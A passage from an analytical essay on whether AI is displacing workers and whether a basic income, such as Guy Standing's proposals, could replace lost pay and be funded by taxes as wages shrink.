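Employment and the unemployment rate can fall together because the rate counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work. Some 178,000 people left the workforce in November, and Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that it shrank by a million over the year. Discouraged workers who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed, so a fall in the workforce could hide displacement. But the retirement of the baby boomers and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown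 are more ordinary causes of the decline. Some economists think that, with fewer people competing for work, the United States needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

In November, hotels, restaurants and bars cut more than 26,000 jobs, transport and warehousing firms nearly 13,000, and government agencies 12,000. These are not the sectors where one would first expect language models to displace workers. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to massive investment in AI. AI can create jobs building data centres while closing off jobs for junior programmers, and the monthly total shows only the net effect.

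One month's job figures prove little. The Labor Department revised its estimate for September and October down by 78,000 jobs, more than would be lost in a month on the gradual path.

Britain is doing worse, though it is not clear that AI is the reason. Unemployment was 4.9 per cent in figures published in August 2026, and 16.2 per cent among people aged 16 to 24, according to the Work Foundation's *UK remains trapped in a deepening jobs drought* (2026). Vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. A shortage of openings hurts young people most, whatever causes it, because they have no job to hold on to. Hiring has slowed for everyone in America too, which is another reason to be cautious about the American payroll study.

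### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

People debating basic income often cite a figure of 87,000 American job cuts attributed to AI between January and May 2026. In the November article on how AI forced the conversation, Mureithi repeated a report that AI had "directly" caused them. The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts employers announce. Its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) gives 87,714, or 22 per cent of all cuts announced in those months. The figure is accurate, but the firm records employers' stated reasons without checking them, so it is inaccurate to say AI "directly" caused the cuts.

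Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,836 in all of 2025, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. The 2026 total averages about 13,000 a month, or a fifth of the pace of the gradual path and a fiftieth of the abrupt one.

Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, about 25,000 in June and July together, fewer than 9,000 from August to October, and 20,992 in November. Changes in AI's abilities don't explain the drop, since AI systems did not get worse at office work over the summer. A few large companies announcing plans in the same month could explain swings like these, as could changes in what is fashionable to tell investors.

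The attribution can be doubted for several reasons. The firm's table lists only one reason for each cut, so if a company reorganises around AI because its sales are falling, somebody has to choose between "Artificial Intelligence" and "Market/Economic Conditions". A company may also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does their work. Commenting on the April figures, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for those roles, according to CME Group (2026). A software company that dismisses 1,000 people to buy chips has reduced employment because of AI, but it may still need somebody to do their jobs.

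Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, rejects the claim that AI is replacing workers en masse. She said "we are not seeing that in the labor data" in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

CME Group (2026) warns that the report also does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Such an announcement is counted in a single month's figures, though the jobs may take four years to go.

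These problems make the count too high or put cuts in the wrong month, but the count also misses some displacement. A firm that does not replace a retiring clerk has nothing to announce, and the payroll records suggest that this is the more common way for AI to reduce employment. The count is a reasonable measure of what companies say about AI but a poor measure of displacement. The range of industries citing AI is still worth watching. In November it included insurance and consumer products as well as technology, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest total on record.

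### The case for gradual change

Many people now use AI at work, but far fewer rely on it. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used it at least a few times a year and 16 per cent said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Using AI a few times a year for small tasks, such as tidying up an email, does not threaten an employee's job. Only about a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing.

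Those who expect gradual change think the pace depends on organisations rather than on AI systems. A company has to find out which tasks a system does reliably, connect it to company records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade staff to use it. Magrini thinks many projects fail because managers start by asking what they can automate, when they should start with a business problem. Even successful projects often automate tasks without eliminating jobs. Andy Challenger described a large company where an AI system answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits, giving human resources staff more time to talk to people about their careers.

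Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to emerge, according to Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*. That is about 53,000 jobs lost a year, before counting any new ones. Germany has about 46 million people in work, so the gradual path would eliminate about 230,000 jobs a year, more than four times as many.

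Many people can end up worse off even if there is no net loss of jobs. Nahles expects the heaviest disruption in business services, banking and insurance. A 55-year-old insurance clerk may not have the skills for the new jobs or live near them, so her loss could be permanent. This is one reason the estimate has not reassured German politicians. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who has been cautious about basic income, now says the question deserves serious consideration.

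### The case for abrupt change

The opposing case starts from how quickly AI systems are improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their score on a standard test of software engineering rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. The Remote Labor Index is a more telling test for employment. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often an AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

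Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

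But these were mostly forecasts of what AI can do, and a forecaster can greatly underestimate AI's abilities and still be about right on jobs. AI improved enormously between November 2022 and June 2026, while total employment in the ADP sample kept growing. Anyone who predicts abrupt displacement has to explain why employment would suddenly start to respond to AI's abilities when it has not done so yet.

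One explanation is that jobs consist of many tasks. A claims handler at an insurance company might spend her week on ten of them. When an AI system can do five, she gets through more claims. When it can do nine, she spends all her time on the tenth, perhaps talking to distressed customers, and may be more valuable than before. When it can do the tenth, the company no longer needs her. Her job disappears suddenly even though the system improved steadily. If thousands of companies use similar systems, many of them could automate the last task within a year or two.

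Procter & Gamble's plan would shrink one workforce by at least 5 per cent a year, about the rate of the abrupt path. A whole economy would move that fast only if many employers made similar plans and the people they let go found no other work. Each company has little reason to consider this wider effect, because it saves the wages while other businesses lose the customers.

The evidence so far fits the gradual path, or something slower, better than the abrupt one. It is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because the payroll data end in June 2026, before the release of systems that can complete two in five freelance projects, and because companies take time to change their hiring plans. A cautious government would plan for the gradual path and have a contingency plan for the abrupt one.

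### Insecurity without unemployment

Standing's precariat could grow even if the unemployment rate stayed the same. The payroll study suggests one way this could happen, through fewer entry-level jobs. A graduate who cannot get a first job in her field usually takes some other job, so she isn't counted as unemployed. But she may spend years in work that doesn't use her training or lead to a better job, as many people in the precariat do.

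Hourly wages in the United States rose by 3 per cent in the year to November 2026, the smallest gain in almost six years, while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent, so the average worker could buy less with an hour's pay. In Britain, real pay in the private sector has been falling since October 2025, according to the Resolution Foundation's *The labour market is changing and not obviously for the better*. Falling real pay also leaves governments with less to tax. There is no good evidence that AI caused the fall in either country, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than by cutting basic salaries. If AI begins to push pay down, bonuses, overtime and freelance fees may fall first.

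Contracts could also become shorter. A company that does not know what its AI systems will be able to do next year has a reason to hire for six months at a time. Permanent employees may feel the effects too. Fortune (2025) reported that the jobs website Glassdoor had warned of "forever layoffs", small cuts repeated through the year that rarely make headlines but frighten office workers. The Resolution Foundation found that zero-hours workers were among those who felt they had the least influence over decisions that affected them.

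The best data don't cover much of this. The ADP study includes only people in full-time jobs, so it leaves out part-timers and freelancers, including many of the people Standing writes about. If a firm replaced a salaried translator with a freelancer who corrects machine translations for a third of the pay, the study would record the lost job but not the freelancer's earnings.

Standing has complained about such gaps for years. His website lists an LSE blog post dated 27 October 2026, "Official statistics conceal labour market inequalities and the plight of the precariat". In the 2021 article for Social Europe, he called today's statistics "unfit for purpose" and traced them to a period when governments mainly wanted to measure unemployment among men.

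Part of Standing's complaint is that unpaid work goes uncounted. Standing (2013) pointed out in *The Future of Work* that pouring tea for a boss counted as work in the twentieth century but looking after a frail relative did not. Standing (2012) made a similar point in *Britain's labour figures hide the real hours we work every day* about the work people do at home after the working day, which British statistics also leave out.

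In her bad month, the parcel packer had one week of paid work and three without. Under the international definition, a person is employed if they did at least an hour's paid work in the survey week. An interviewer who asked about her first week would count her as employed, and one who asked about her third would probably count her as unemployed. Neither would learn how little she earned or how much she worked over the month.

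Standing is right that this makes the unemployment rate a poor warning signal, but the same problem also limits his own case. If precarity doesn't appear in the statistics, they can't show that AI is increasing it, and a government would have to act on the payroll evidence and guess at the rest. Governments could get better figures by using tax and payroll records to track the same people's income from month to month and count how often it collapses, but those records wouldn't show how many hours people spent looking for their next job.

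## How much of a displaced worker's loss would a basic income make good?

A basic income would make good only a small part of most full-time employees' loss. At the most generous level in Standing's 2019 plans for Britain, it would be worth about two-thirds of a part-time courier's take-home pay, a fifth of a typical full-time employee's and an eighth of a well-paid professional's. He intended it only as a modest addition to low and irregular earnings, and a worker whom AI displaces may have no earnings to add it to.

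### Standing's figures against British pay

In his 2019 report for John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, Standing proposed testing several payments in local pilots. The most generous would give every adult £100 a week and every child £50, replacing all means-tested benefits except housing benefit. A smaller one would give working-age adults £70 a week and keep means-tested benefits, but reduce them by counting the payment as income. The smallest would add £50 a week to whatever people already had.

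Standing did not expect a government to start at £100. He called that level "realistically aspirational", meaning ministers might be able to afford it within a five-year term. He told the BBC in the same year that the first payment might be about £48 a week, according to Wikipedia's *Guy Standing (economist)*. Common Sense Policy Group's *Act Now* similarly recommends starting with £75 a week for each adult and £50 for each child, and raising the payment over time.

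Standing's top payment of £100 a week in 2019 is equivalent to about £130 now, because prices have risen by about a third. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) puts the median full-time employee's earnings at £766.60 a week in April 2025. Median hourly pay rose by 5.9 per cent over the following year, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*. If weekly pay rose at the same rate, the median would be about £810. Standing's top payment is 16 per cent of that, and the £50 version, now equivalent to about £65, is 8 per cent. These shares would fall if the payment did not keep up with wages. Median monthly pay rose by 4.4 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to ONS's *Earnings and employment from Pay As You Earn Real Time Information, UK* (2026).

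People who lose a job lose their take-home pay, so that is the fairer comparison. The courier and the professional below are made up. The courier works about 16 hours a week at around the minimum wage. The professional earns slightly more than £1,473.50 a week, the threshold for the top tenth of full-time employees in 2025, according to bbc.bm. The take-home figures are rough estimates for employees in England who pay nothing into a pension.

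| Worker | Weekly pay | Weekly take-home pay | £65 as a share of take-home pay | £130 as a share of take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time courier | £200 | £200 | 33% | 65% |
| Median full-time employee | £810 | £650 | 10% | 20% |
| Well-paid professional | £1,500 | £1,070 | 6% | 12% |

Suppose the courier pays £110 a week for a room in a shared flat. If a delivery robot takes over his round, a basic income of £130 a week covers the rent and leaves him £20. The professional is a tax adviser whose mortgage costs £1,800 a month, or about £415 a week, and the basic income covers less than a third of that. Standing would keep housing benefit, which could help the courier but not the adviser, because it goes to people who rent. The British state helps people with mortgages only by lending them money towards the interest. The adviser probably has savings and redundancy pay, which the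 courier doesn't, but she may also have twenty years of mortgage payments left.

The 65 per cent figure makes the courier sound safer than he is. He was poor to begin with, and hardly anyone in Britain could live on £130 a week for long without help with the rent. Many low-paid people also have more to lose than he does. Gover (2026) reports in *Hospitality wages fall for first time in over two years* that employees in hotels and restaurants earned an average of £349 a week in August 2026. For someone on that wage, £130 would be about two-fifths of take-home pay.

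People's gains from the reform also depend on the benefits they can already claim. Universal Credit pays a single adult over 25 a little under £100 a week, before any help with housing. Standing's top payment of £130 would replace it, so the displaced courier would be only about £30 a week better off. But he would get the money without a wait or an appointment, and he could keep it when he found another round. If the tax adviser has more than £16,000 in savings, she cannot claim Universal Credit, so she would gain the whole £130. She may therefore gain more money than he does, even though she would still be much further below her old income than he would be below his.

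Families would do better, because the payment goes to individuals. A couple with two children would get about £390 a week, nearly enough for the adviser's mortgage. But the dividend does not rise when somebody loses a job, so they would have been getting the same £390 while she was working, and may have taken on the mortgage with that in mind. Her income would still fall by £1,070 a week, though she would be left with more than if there were no dividend.

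A basic income can work more like insurance if a government pays for it by withdrawing a tax relief. In Britain people pay no income tax on roughly the first £12,500 they earn each year, which saves a basic-rate taxpayer £48 a week. Standing reported in 2019 that the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, wanted to abolish this allowance and pay everyone £48 a week instead. He thought this could be a step towards a basic income. A median earner would pay £48 more in tax and receive £48, so her income would stay the same while she was employed. If she lost her job, the extra tax would stop and the payment would continue. This would protect her against displacement, but the payment equals only 7 per cent of her take-home pay.

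### What people did with the money

Standing (2024) reports in *A US Basic Income Experiment that Wasn't* that there had been more than 100 basic income experiments of one kind or another. Most paid people on low incomes, for a few years at most, in places where employers were hiring, so they are better evidence of how people use extra money than of how well it replaces a wage.

The best-known recent trial is by OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped to fund. From November 2020 it gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month (Offsetting Behaviour, *Basic income, again*, 2024). The recipients lived in Illinois and Texas and had an average household income of $29,000 a year (Baggott, *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, 2024), which the payment raised by about 40 per cent.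 It was a large top-up for people who mostly kept earning, much as Standing imagines a basic income would be.

Mureithi reports that the recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* said that American guaranteed-income pilots consistently show this pattern. The researchers found no significant improvement in physical health, and mental health improved only in the first year. But recipients were more likely than the comparison group to look for and apply for jobs, and in the final year they were 14 per cent more likely to be in education or training. By the third year, Black recipients were 26 per cent more likely to have started or helped to start a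 business.

Standing wrote his August 2024 critique after Chris Giles, a *Financial Times* columnist, used the results to dismiss basic income. Standing argued that OpenResearch had not tested a basic income. It chose people aged 21 to 40 from households with incomes below three times the official poverty line, and left out households where anyone received disability benefits. It paid only one person in each household, so a mother of three may have shared the $1,000 four ways while someone living alone kept it all. About 50 people in each county got the money, so the trial could not show what happens when a whole community has more income. Some recipients probably also lost means-tested benefits because of the payment, which gave them a reason to work less. A proper basic income would remove that reason.

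These are good reasons not to treat the trial as a forecast of a national scheme. Standing's attempts to explain away the fall in working hours are less convincing. He points out that 87 per cent of the participants were volunteers and that the trial began at the height of the pandemic, but both are true of the comparison group too. He stresses that employment rose among recipients, but it rose in both groups, as one would expect after a pandemic, and the recipients ended slightly behind. He also speculates that filling in time diaries for the researchers took about as much time as the hours lost, though the comparison group had to fill in the same surveys. His best point is that the comparison group had the higher employment rate before the payments started, so some of the gap in employment may have nothing to do with the money. Most likely, the payment reduced paid work slightly, by about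 11 minutes a day, among people who had working hours to cut.

Finland's trial came closer to the situation of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, with no requirement to look for work. The amount was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so the main changes were that officials stopped checking on recipients and that recipients could keep the money if they found a job. Recipients worked slightly more days than other unemployed people. They also reported less mental strain and loneliness, more confidence in their future and more trust in other people. One man set up a workshop making shaman drums. He credited the end of the job-search rules, which had taken up his days, rather than the money.

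The Finnish results suggest that unemployed people are better off with an unconditional payment even if it is no larger than their previous benefit. This supports Standing's argument about supplication and officials' discretion. But the evidence on wellbeing comes from a survey that most people did not answer, and recipients were more likely to answer it than non-recipients. The government also introduced new rules for other unemployed people in 2018, which made it harder to compare employment between the two groups. Unemployment in Finland was falling at the time, so people who wanted a job had a fair chance of finding one.

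A German trial paid much more. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the German Institute for Economic Research published results in April 2025. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, so the payment raised their incomes by roughly 45% to 110%. They went on working about 40 hours a week, the same as a comparison group of nearly 1,600 people. They were more satisfied with their lives, and they saved much of the money. Saving makes sense when a payment will stop, but a displaced worker on £130 a week could not do it. The sample was also smaller than the minimum of 1,000 recipients that Standing recommended in a 2021 article on designing pilots.

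According to openDemocracy, Standing was a technical adviser to the Welsh government's scheme, which offered £1,600 a month before tax for two years to everyone who left the care system at 18 during one year. More than 600 young people took part. After tax, the payment came to about £295 a week, more than twice Standing's top figure at today's prices. In early interviews, recipients said they felt more secure about money. They are about the same age as the people employers have stopped hiring in jobs exposed to AI, and a payment of this size would be a great help to a graduate who has never had a salary. But young people leaving care often have no parents to fall back on, so the money may matter more to them than to most 18-year-olds.

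Standing's favourite trial is one he helped to run in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh in 2011 and 2012. He wrote in 2024 that everybody in nine villages received the payment and nobody in 13 others did. Adults got 200 rupees a month at first, which the organisers later raised to keep up with prices. Payments lasted 12 to 17 months. Standing reports that recipients became more likely to buy materials and start small businesses. Because whole villages took part, a woman who bought a sewing machine could sell clothes to neighbours who also had a little more to spend.

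The villagers had skills and customers but lacked the cash for seed, tools or a machine, and a small regular payment solved that problem. The displaced tax adviser already has a laptop and twenty years of experience, but she has lost her clients to an AI system that gives the same advice for much less, and £130 a week does not bring them back. She might start some other business, but the Indian results are weak evidence about her chances.

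Standing bases the case for a basic income on rights, so he does not think it depends on any of this evidence. He argued in 2019 that pilots are useful mainly for answering objections, such as the claim that people will become lazy, and for finding out what other help recipients need. In 2024 he wrote that a pilot is better at uncovering how and why a policy works than at settling whether it is right. That is reasonable for a question about rights, but whether a given payment is enough to live on after losing a job is a question of fact, and a trial could help to answer it.

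### A permanent payment in a country short of jobs

No trial has yet tested a permanent payment to a whole country in which many recipients cannot find work.

Most basic income trials last three years or less, and participants know the payments will end. Leaving a good job for a three-year payment would be a big risk, so short trials may understate how many people would stop working if the money came for life. They may also overstate it, because a 25-year-old might use the three years to study before the money ends, and so appear to be working less. The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly set out to pay about 5,000 villagers for 12 years. Standing also draws on what he calls an accidental pilot in North Carolina, where a Native American community began sharing out its casino profits while researchers happened to be studying local children. After 16 years, Standing reports,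 children in the families that received the money were on average a year ahead at school. Those payments were open-ended, as Alaska's dividend is, but jobs were still available in both places.

Trials also cannot show what a national payment would do to prices, especially rents. OpenResearch's 50 recipients per county, for example, would have been too few to affect local rents. In a town with 1,000 flats to let and 1,100 households that want one, a trial that gives one household £130 a week may help it outbid another, but rents in the town stay where they are. If all 1,100 households get £130, they compete for the same flats with more money, and landlords can take much of the payment in higher rent until somebody builds more homes.

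Displacement changes this calculation. If most of a town has lost £650 a week in wages and gained £130, people have less to spend on rent, and rents should fall. The more worrying case is a town where one worker in ten has been displaced. The other nine have both their wages and the payment, so rents may rise, and the tenth has to pay the higher rent out of the payment alone. Britain would look more like this second town on both the gradual and the abrupt path. How badly displaced workers fared would depend partly on whether the government taxed back the payment from those still in work.

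Standing expects some of the wider effects to be good. He cites cash transfer schemes in other countries in which every $100 paid out generated another $200 of income, as recipients spent the money in local shops and shopkeepers spent it again. Charities and governments brought that money into poor areas from outside. But a national basic income would come largely from levies on people and companies in the same country, so part of the gain in one place would be a loss in another. Some gain would probably remain, because property owners tend to save more of their income than low-paid workers do. A universal payment would also avoid a problem researchers noticed in an earlier Kenyan project, in which neighbours who received nothing became less satisfied with their lives.

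The lack of jobs might matter most. In the OpenResearch trial, the extra education and job searching look like investments in finding better work. If AI has taken over the occupation a recipient is training for, the same effort earns her nothing. The effect on wellbeing could also fade. It lasted about a year in the trial, and a 55-year-old insurance clerk who cannot find another job would depend on the payment for more than a decade before her state pension started.

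A government could run a better test when a large employer closes a call centre because an AI system can handle the calls. It could pay everyone in the town a basic income for several years and compare the town with a similar one without the payment. This would fit Standing's view that pilots should cover whole communities. It would show how displaced people live on the payment and what happens to local rents, but not what would happen if the whole country had the payment permanently.

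### Losses other than pay

Even a payment as large as the old wage might not make up for the loss of a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, in which 81 per cent said they were satisfied with their jobs. About a quarter of workers value the pay and benefits most, a third the work for its own sake, 23 per cent the company and sense of belonging, and 17 per cent the recognition. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

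He also asked what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would make them leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120 per cent. That share is almost the same among people on low incomes (21 per cent) and high ones (22 per cent), and slightly lower among blue-collar workers (17 per cent) than white-collar ones (21 per cent). This suggests that some people in low-paid and blue-collar jobs also find meaning in their work. It doesn't show how the precariat feels, however, because low pay is only part of what Standing means by the term. A nursery assistant who has worked in the same place for fifteen years may love a badly paid job that an agency worker on weekly contracts would happily leave.

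In the same answers, the typical person who works mainly for pay would leave for 70 per cent of their salary, and the typical person who values the work for its own sake would want 80 per cent. For a median earner on £810 a week, that is roughly £570 to £650, or between four and five times Standing's top payment. This suggests that most people regard the pay as the larger part of what they would lose, but the answers concern leaving by choice. A worker whose employer replaces her with software may feel useless on an income that would let someone who chose to leave feel free.

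Standing responds to worries about the loss of meaning by arguing that people confuse labour with work. Labour is what people do in paid jobs, while work also includes caring for relatives, bringing up children and helping to run a community. He complains that OpenResearch's trial used a "sexist" idea of work, which left out looking after children and sick relatives. If a woman gave up a three-hour shift to take her father to hospital, OpenResearch would record three hours less work, but Standing would say she had swapped one kind of work for another. On this view, people who lose their jobs to AI could find purpose and company in unpaid work, as long as they had an income. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes this common reply as the claim that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

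Some of the evidence supports Standing. Jacobs found that people who value their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer, or do something similar to work, if they had a guaranteed income and could no longer do their job. Standing wrote in 2019 that a pilot in Ontario had led to a substantial increase in voluntary work. But people may act very differently from how they expect to, and recipients in the OpenResearch trial spent the largest part of the time they gained on leisure. This is only weak evidence against Standing, because they gained little more than an hour a week, which is hardly enough to take up a new role in the community.

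The strength of Standing's reply depends on what a person got from the job. It works well for those who mainly valued other people's company. A canteen worker who liked chatting to the regulars could get much of that from a lunch club for pensioners. It works less well for people who valued the work itself, because they are often attached to a particular skill. The Polish translator can still translate poems for pleasure, but part of her satisfaction came from a patient or a court needing her to get it right. The reply is weak for the 17 per cent who valued recognition. Standing would like society to respect a carer as much as an accountant, and he may be right that it should, but a payment that goes equally to carers and to people who do nothing for anyone does not give carers that respect. Status might matter less if millions of people lost their jobs together and nobody could blame them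 for it, but Jacobs asked people about a world in which most of their neighbours still go to work.

Unpaid work also costs money. Volunteers pay bus fares, clubs need rooms and organisers, and a person looking after a grandchild still has to heat the house. The courier might well spend his free days coaching a football team if his rent were covered. The tax adviser, with £130 a week and a mortgage of £415, would probably spend hers looking for any paid job, and Standing would count much of that effort as work-for-labour. His answer to the loss of meaning therefore depends on a payment large enough for people to afford unpaid work, and the amounts he has proposed fall furthest short of that for the people with the most to lose.

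## Can taxes pay for a basic income when wages shrink?

Taxes could still pay for a modest basic income if wages shrank, but most of the money would have to come from capital or spending. Wage taxes would fail first, and the levies on rent that Standing favours would probably cover only part of the cost. The problem is hardest for countries whose workers lose jobs to foreign-owned AI, because much of the income that replaces their wages goes to people those countries cannot easily tax.

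### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the total of all the payments. In 2019 Standing suggested starting at £48 a week, and paying that to 60 million people would have cost about £150 billion a year, according to the BBC's *Basic income of £48 a week in UK urged*.

A basic income's net cost is lower than its gross cost, because many people pay some of the money back in extra tax. If a village of ten people pays everyone £100, the gross cost is £1,000. To fund it, the five richer villagers could pay £160 each in new tax and the five poorer ones £40 each. Each richer villager would then be £60 worse off and each poorer one £60 better off, so the net transfer from richer to poorer would be only £300.

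According to Citizen's Income Trust, the publisher of Standing's *Battling Eight Giants* promised a basic income at "almost zero net cost". Some people could still be worse off even if that is true. Someone who loses a tax relief worth £3,000 a year and gains £48 a week in effect pays about £500 a year more in tax.

Displacement raises the net cost even though the gross cost stays the same. If two of the richer villagers lose their jobs and can now pay only £40 each, the village collects £760. The three who still have good jobs would have to pay £240 each, instead of £160, to make up the difference.

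### Standing's figures for Britain

Standing hoped to avoid a steep rise in income tax by ending tax reliefs, the exemptions and deductions that let people and companies pay less. In his 2019 report, he counted 1,156 of them. The Treasury had no estimate for more than 900, but the 209 "principal" reliefs cost it over £400 billion a year. He told the BBC that the total was £420 billion and that scrapping the reliefs would pay for a basic income. On these figures, the £48 payment would take just over a third of that total. His most generous version, £100 a week for adults and £50 for children, would have cost roughly £315 billion, or three-quarters of the total, before subtracting the benefits it would replace.

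Standing conceded in the report that the government could not easily recover all the money it loses through tax reliefs. The main criticism is that much of it would have to come from ordinary people. The most expensive relief is the tax-free allowance, which almost every worker uses. Helen Whately, then deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, told the BBC that scrapping it would mean "hammering ordinary workers in the pocket". Standing replies that an equal payment would be fairer, because the allowance is worth most to people on higher incomes and least to those who earn too little to use all of it. That is a good argument for replacing the allowance with a payment of about £48, but the payment would use up the money saved. To pay more, the government would have to end other popular reliefs, such as those on pension contributions. People would then save less in pensions, so the Treasury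 would collect less than its estimates imply.

Abolishing tax reliefs would raise less money if AI shrank people's wages, because the most expensive reliefs reduce taxes on wages.

Standing also noted that Britain collected tax equal to 35 per cent of its output, compared with an average of 40 per cent in the European Union and 47 per cent in France. Matching the European average would have brought in about £110 billion in 2019, nearly three-quarters of the cost of the £48 payment. He expected further savings, for example because healthier people would need the National Health Service less, but admitted that these are hard to estimate. The OpenResearch trial found no significant improvement in physical health, so a cautious finance minister would not count on them.

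Standing knew that income tax is an unpopular way to pay for a basic income. In a Populus poll he cited, support fell when the question mentioned income tax, and 73 per cent of opponents thought a basic income unaffordable. He concluded that governments should look for other sources, including cutting company subsidies and charging levies on patents and copyright, digital platforms, land, pollution and the use of personal data. He did not commit to a particular mix.

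Unlike income tax, these levies don't depend on wages, but some would hold up better than others. Land cannot leave the country, so a tax on its value is dependable. A pollution levy raises less money as it gets companies to pollute less. A company can reduce what it owes on its patents by moving them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having its British business pay that subsidiary to use them.

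### The same payment at two labour shares

Suppose a government pays everyone, children included, a fifth of output per head. In Britain that would be very roughly £165 a week, somewhat more than Standing's top payment for adults at today's prices. The total cost is a fifth of national output, and the tax rate needed to cover it depends on what share of output the government can tax.

| What the government taxes | Rate if the labour share is 60% | Rate if the labour share is 30% |
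|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 33% | 67% |
| Capital income only | 50% | 29% |
| Capital income, half of it beyond reach abroad | 100% | 57% |

Raising 20 per cent of output from wages requires a tax rate of one-third when workers receive 60 per cent of output, and two-thirds when they receive 30 per cent. Over the same change, capital income rises from 40 to 70 per cent of output, so the rate needed to raise that sum from capital falls from 50 to about 29 per cent. But if half of that 70 per cent belongs to owners abroad whom the government cannot tax, the rate on the remaining 35 per cent has to be about 57 per cent.

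All these rates come on top of existing taxes, though the payment would replace some benefits. They assume that nobody works less, invests less or moves money abroad because of the tax.

Total wages need not fall when labour's share of output falls. If AI doubled output while the labour share halved from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages would not change. A basic income frozen at a fifth of the old output would cost a tenth of the new output, and a 14 per cent tax on capital income would pay for it. Higher rates would be needed if output barely grew, or if the government raised the payment as fast as output.

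### Why taxes on wages fail first

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask which taxes a government should rely on as AI takes over more work. They start with wages because most rich countries depend heavily on taxing them. People work less as the tax rate rises, which limits how much the government can collect. If *s* is the labour share and *e* measures how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay, the most the government can raise, as a share of output, is *s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*).

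If *e* is 0.5, people work about half a per cent less when their take-home pay falls by 1 per cent. The government can then raise at most 46 per cent of output from wages when the labour share is 60 per cent. When the labour share is 30 per cent, the limit is 26 per cent, at a tax rate of 87 per cent. A basic income costing 20 per cent of output would leave 6 per cent of output for hospitals, schools, pensions and everything else. The maximum revenue from wages approaches zero as the labour share does.

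Tax revenue starts to fall with the first displaced worker. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that, across rich countries, tax takes about a third of what an employer spends on an employee. Suppose a British insurer spends £40,000 a year on a clerk, of which about £13,000 goes to the government. If the insurer replaces her with an AI system that costs £10,000 a year, its profit rises by £30,000. Corporation tax of 25 per cent on that profit brings in £7,500, so the Treasury loses more than £5,000 a year before it pays the clerk anything.

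### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, as value added tax (VAT) does, chiefly because it does not penalise saving. Suppose a woman has £100 and can earn 5 per cent by saving it for a year. With a consumption tax of 25 per cent, she can buy £80 worth of goods now or £84 worth next year, so saving still earns her 5 per cent. If the government instead takes half of her income from capital, she can buy £100 worth now or £102.50 worth next year. Saving then earns her only half as much, so she has less reason to do it, and over time the economy has less to invest.

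A consumption tax also reaches people who live on wealth. The paper proves that a permanent 25 per cent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. Few investors would believe a government that openly imposed the one-off tax and promised never to do it again.

The drawback of funding a basic income with a consumption tax is that recipients pay the tax too. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two-thirds of income in the United States, so a basic income worth 20 per cent of output would require a consumption tax of about 30 per cent. If prices rose by the same amount, a displaced courier's basic income of £130 a week would buy only what £100 buys now. To give him what £130 buys now, the government would have to pay him more and tax more.

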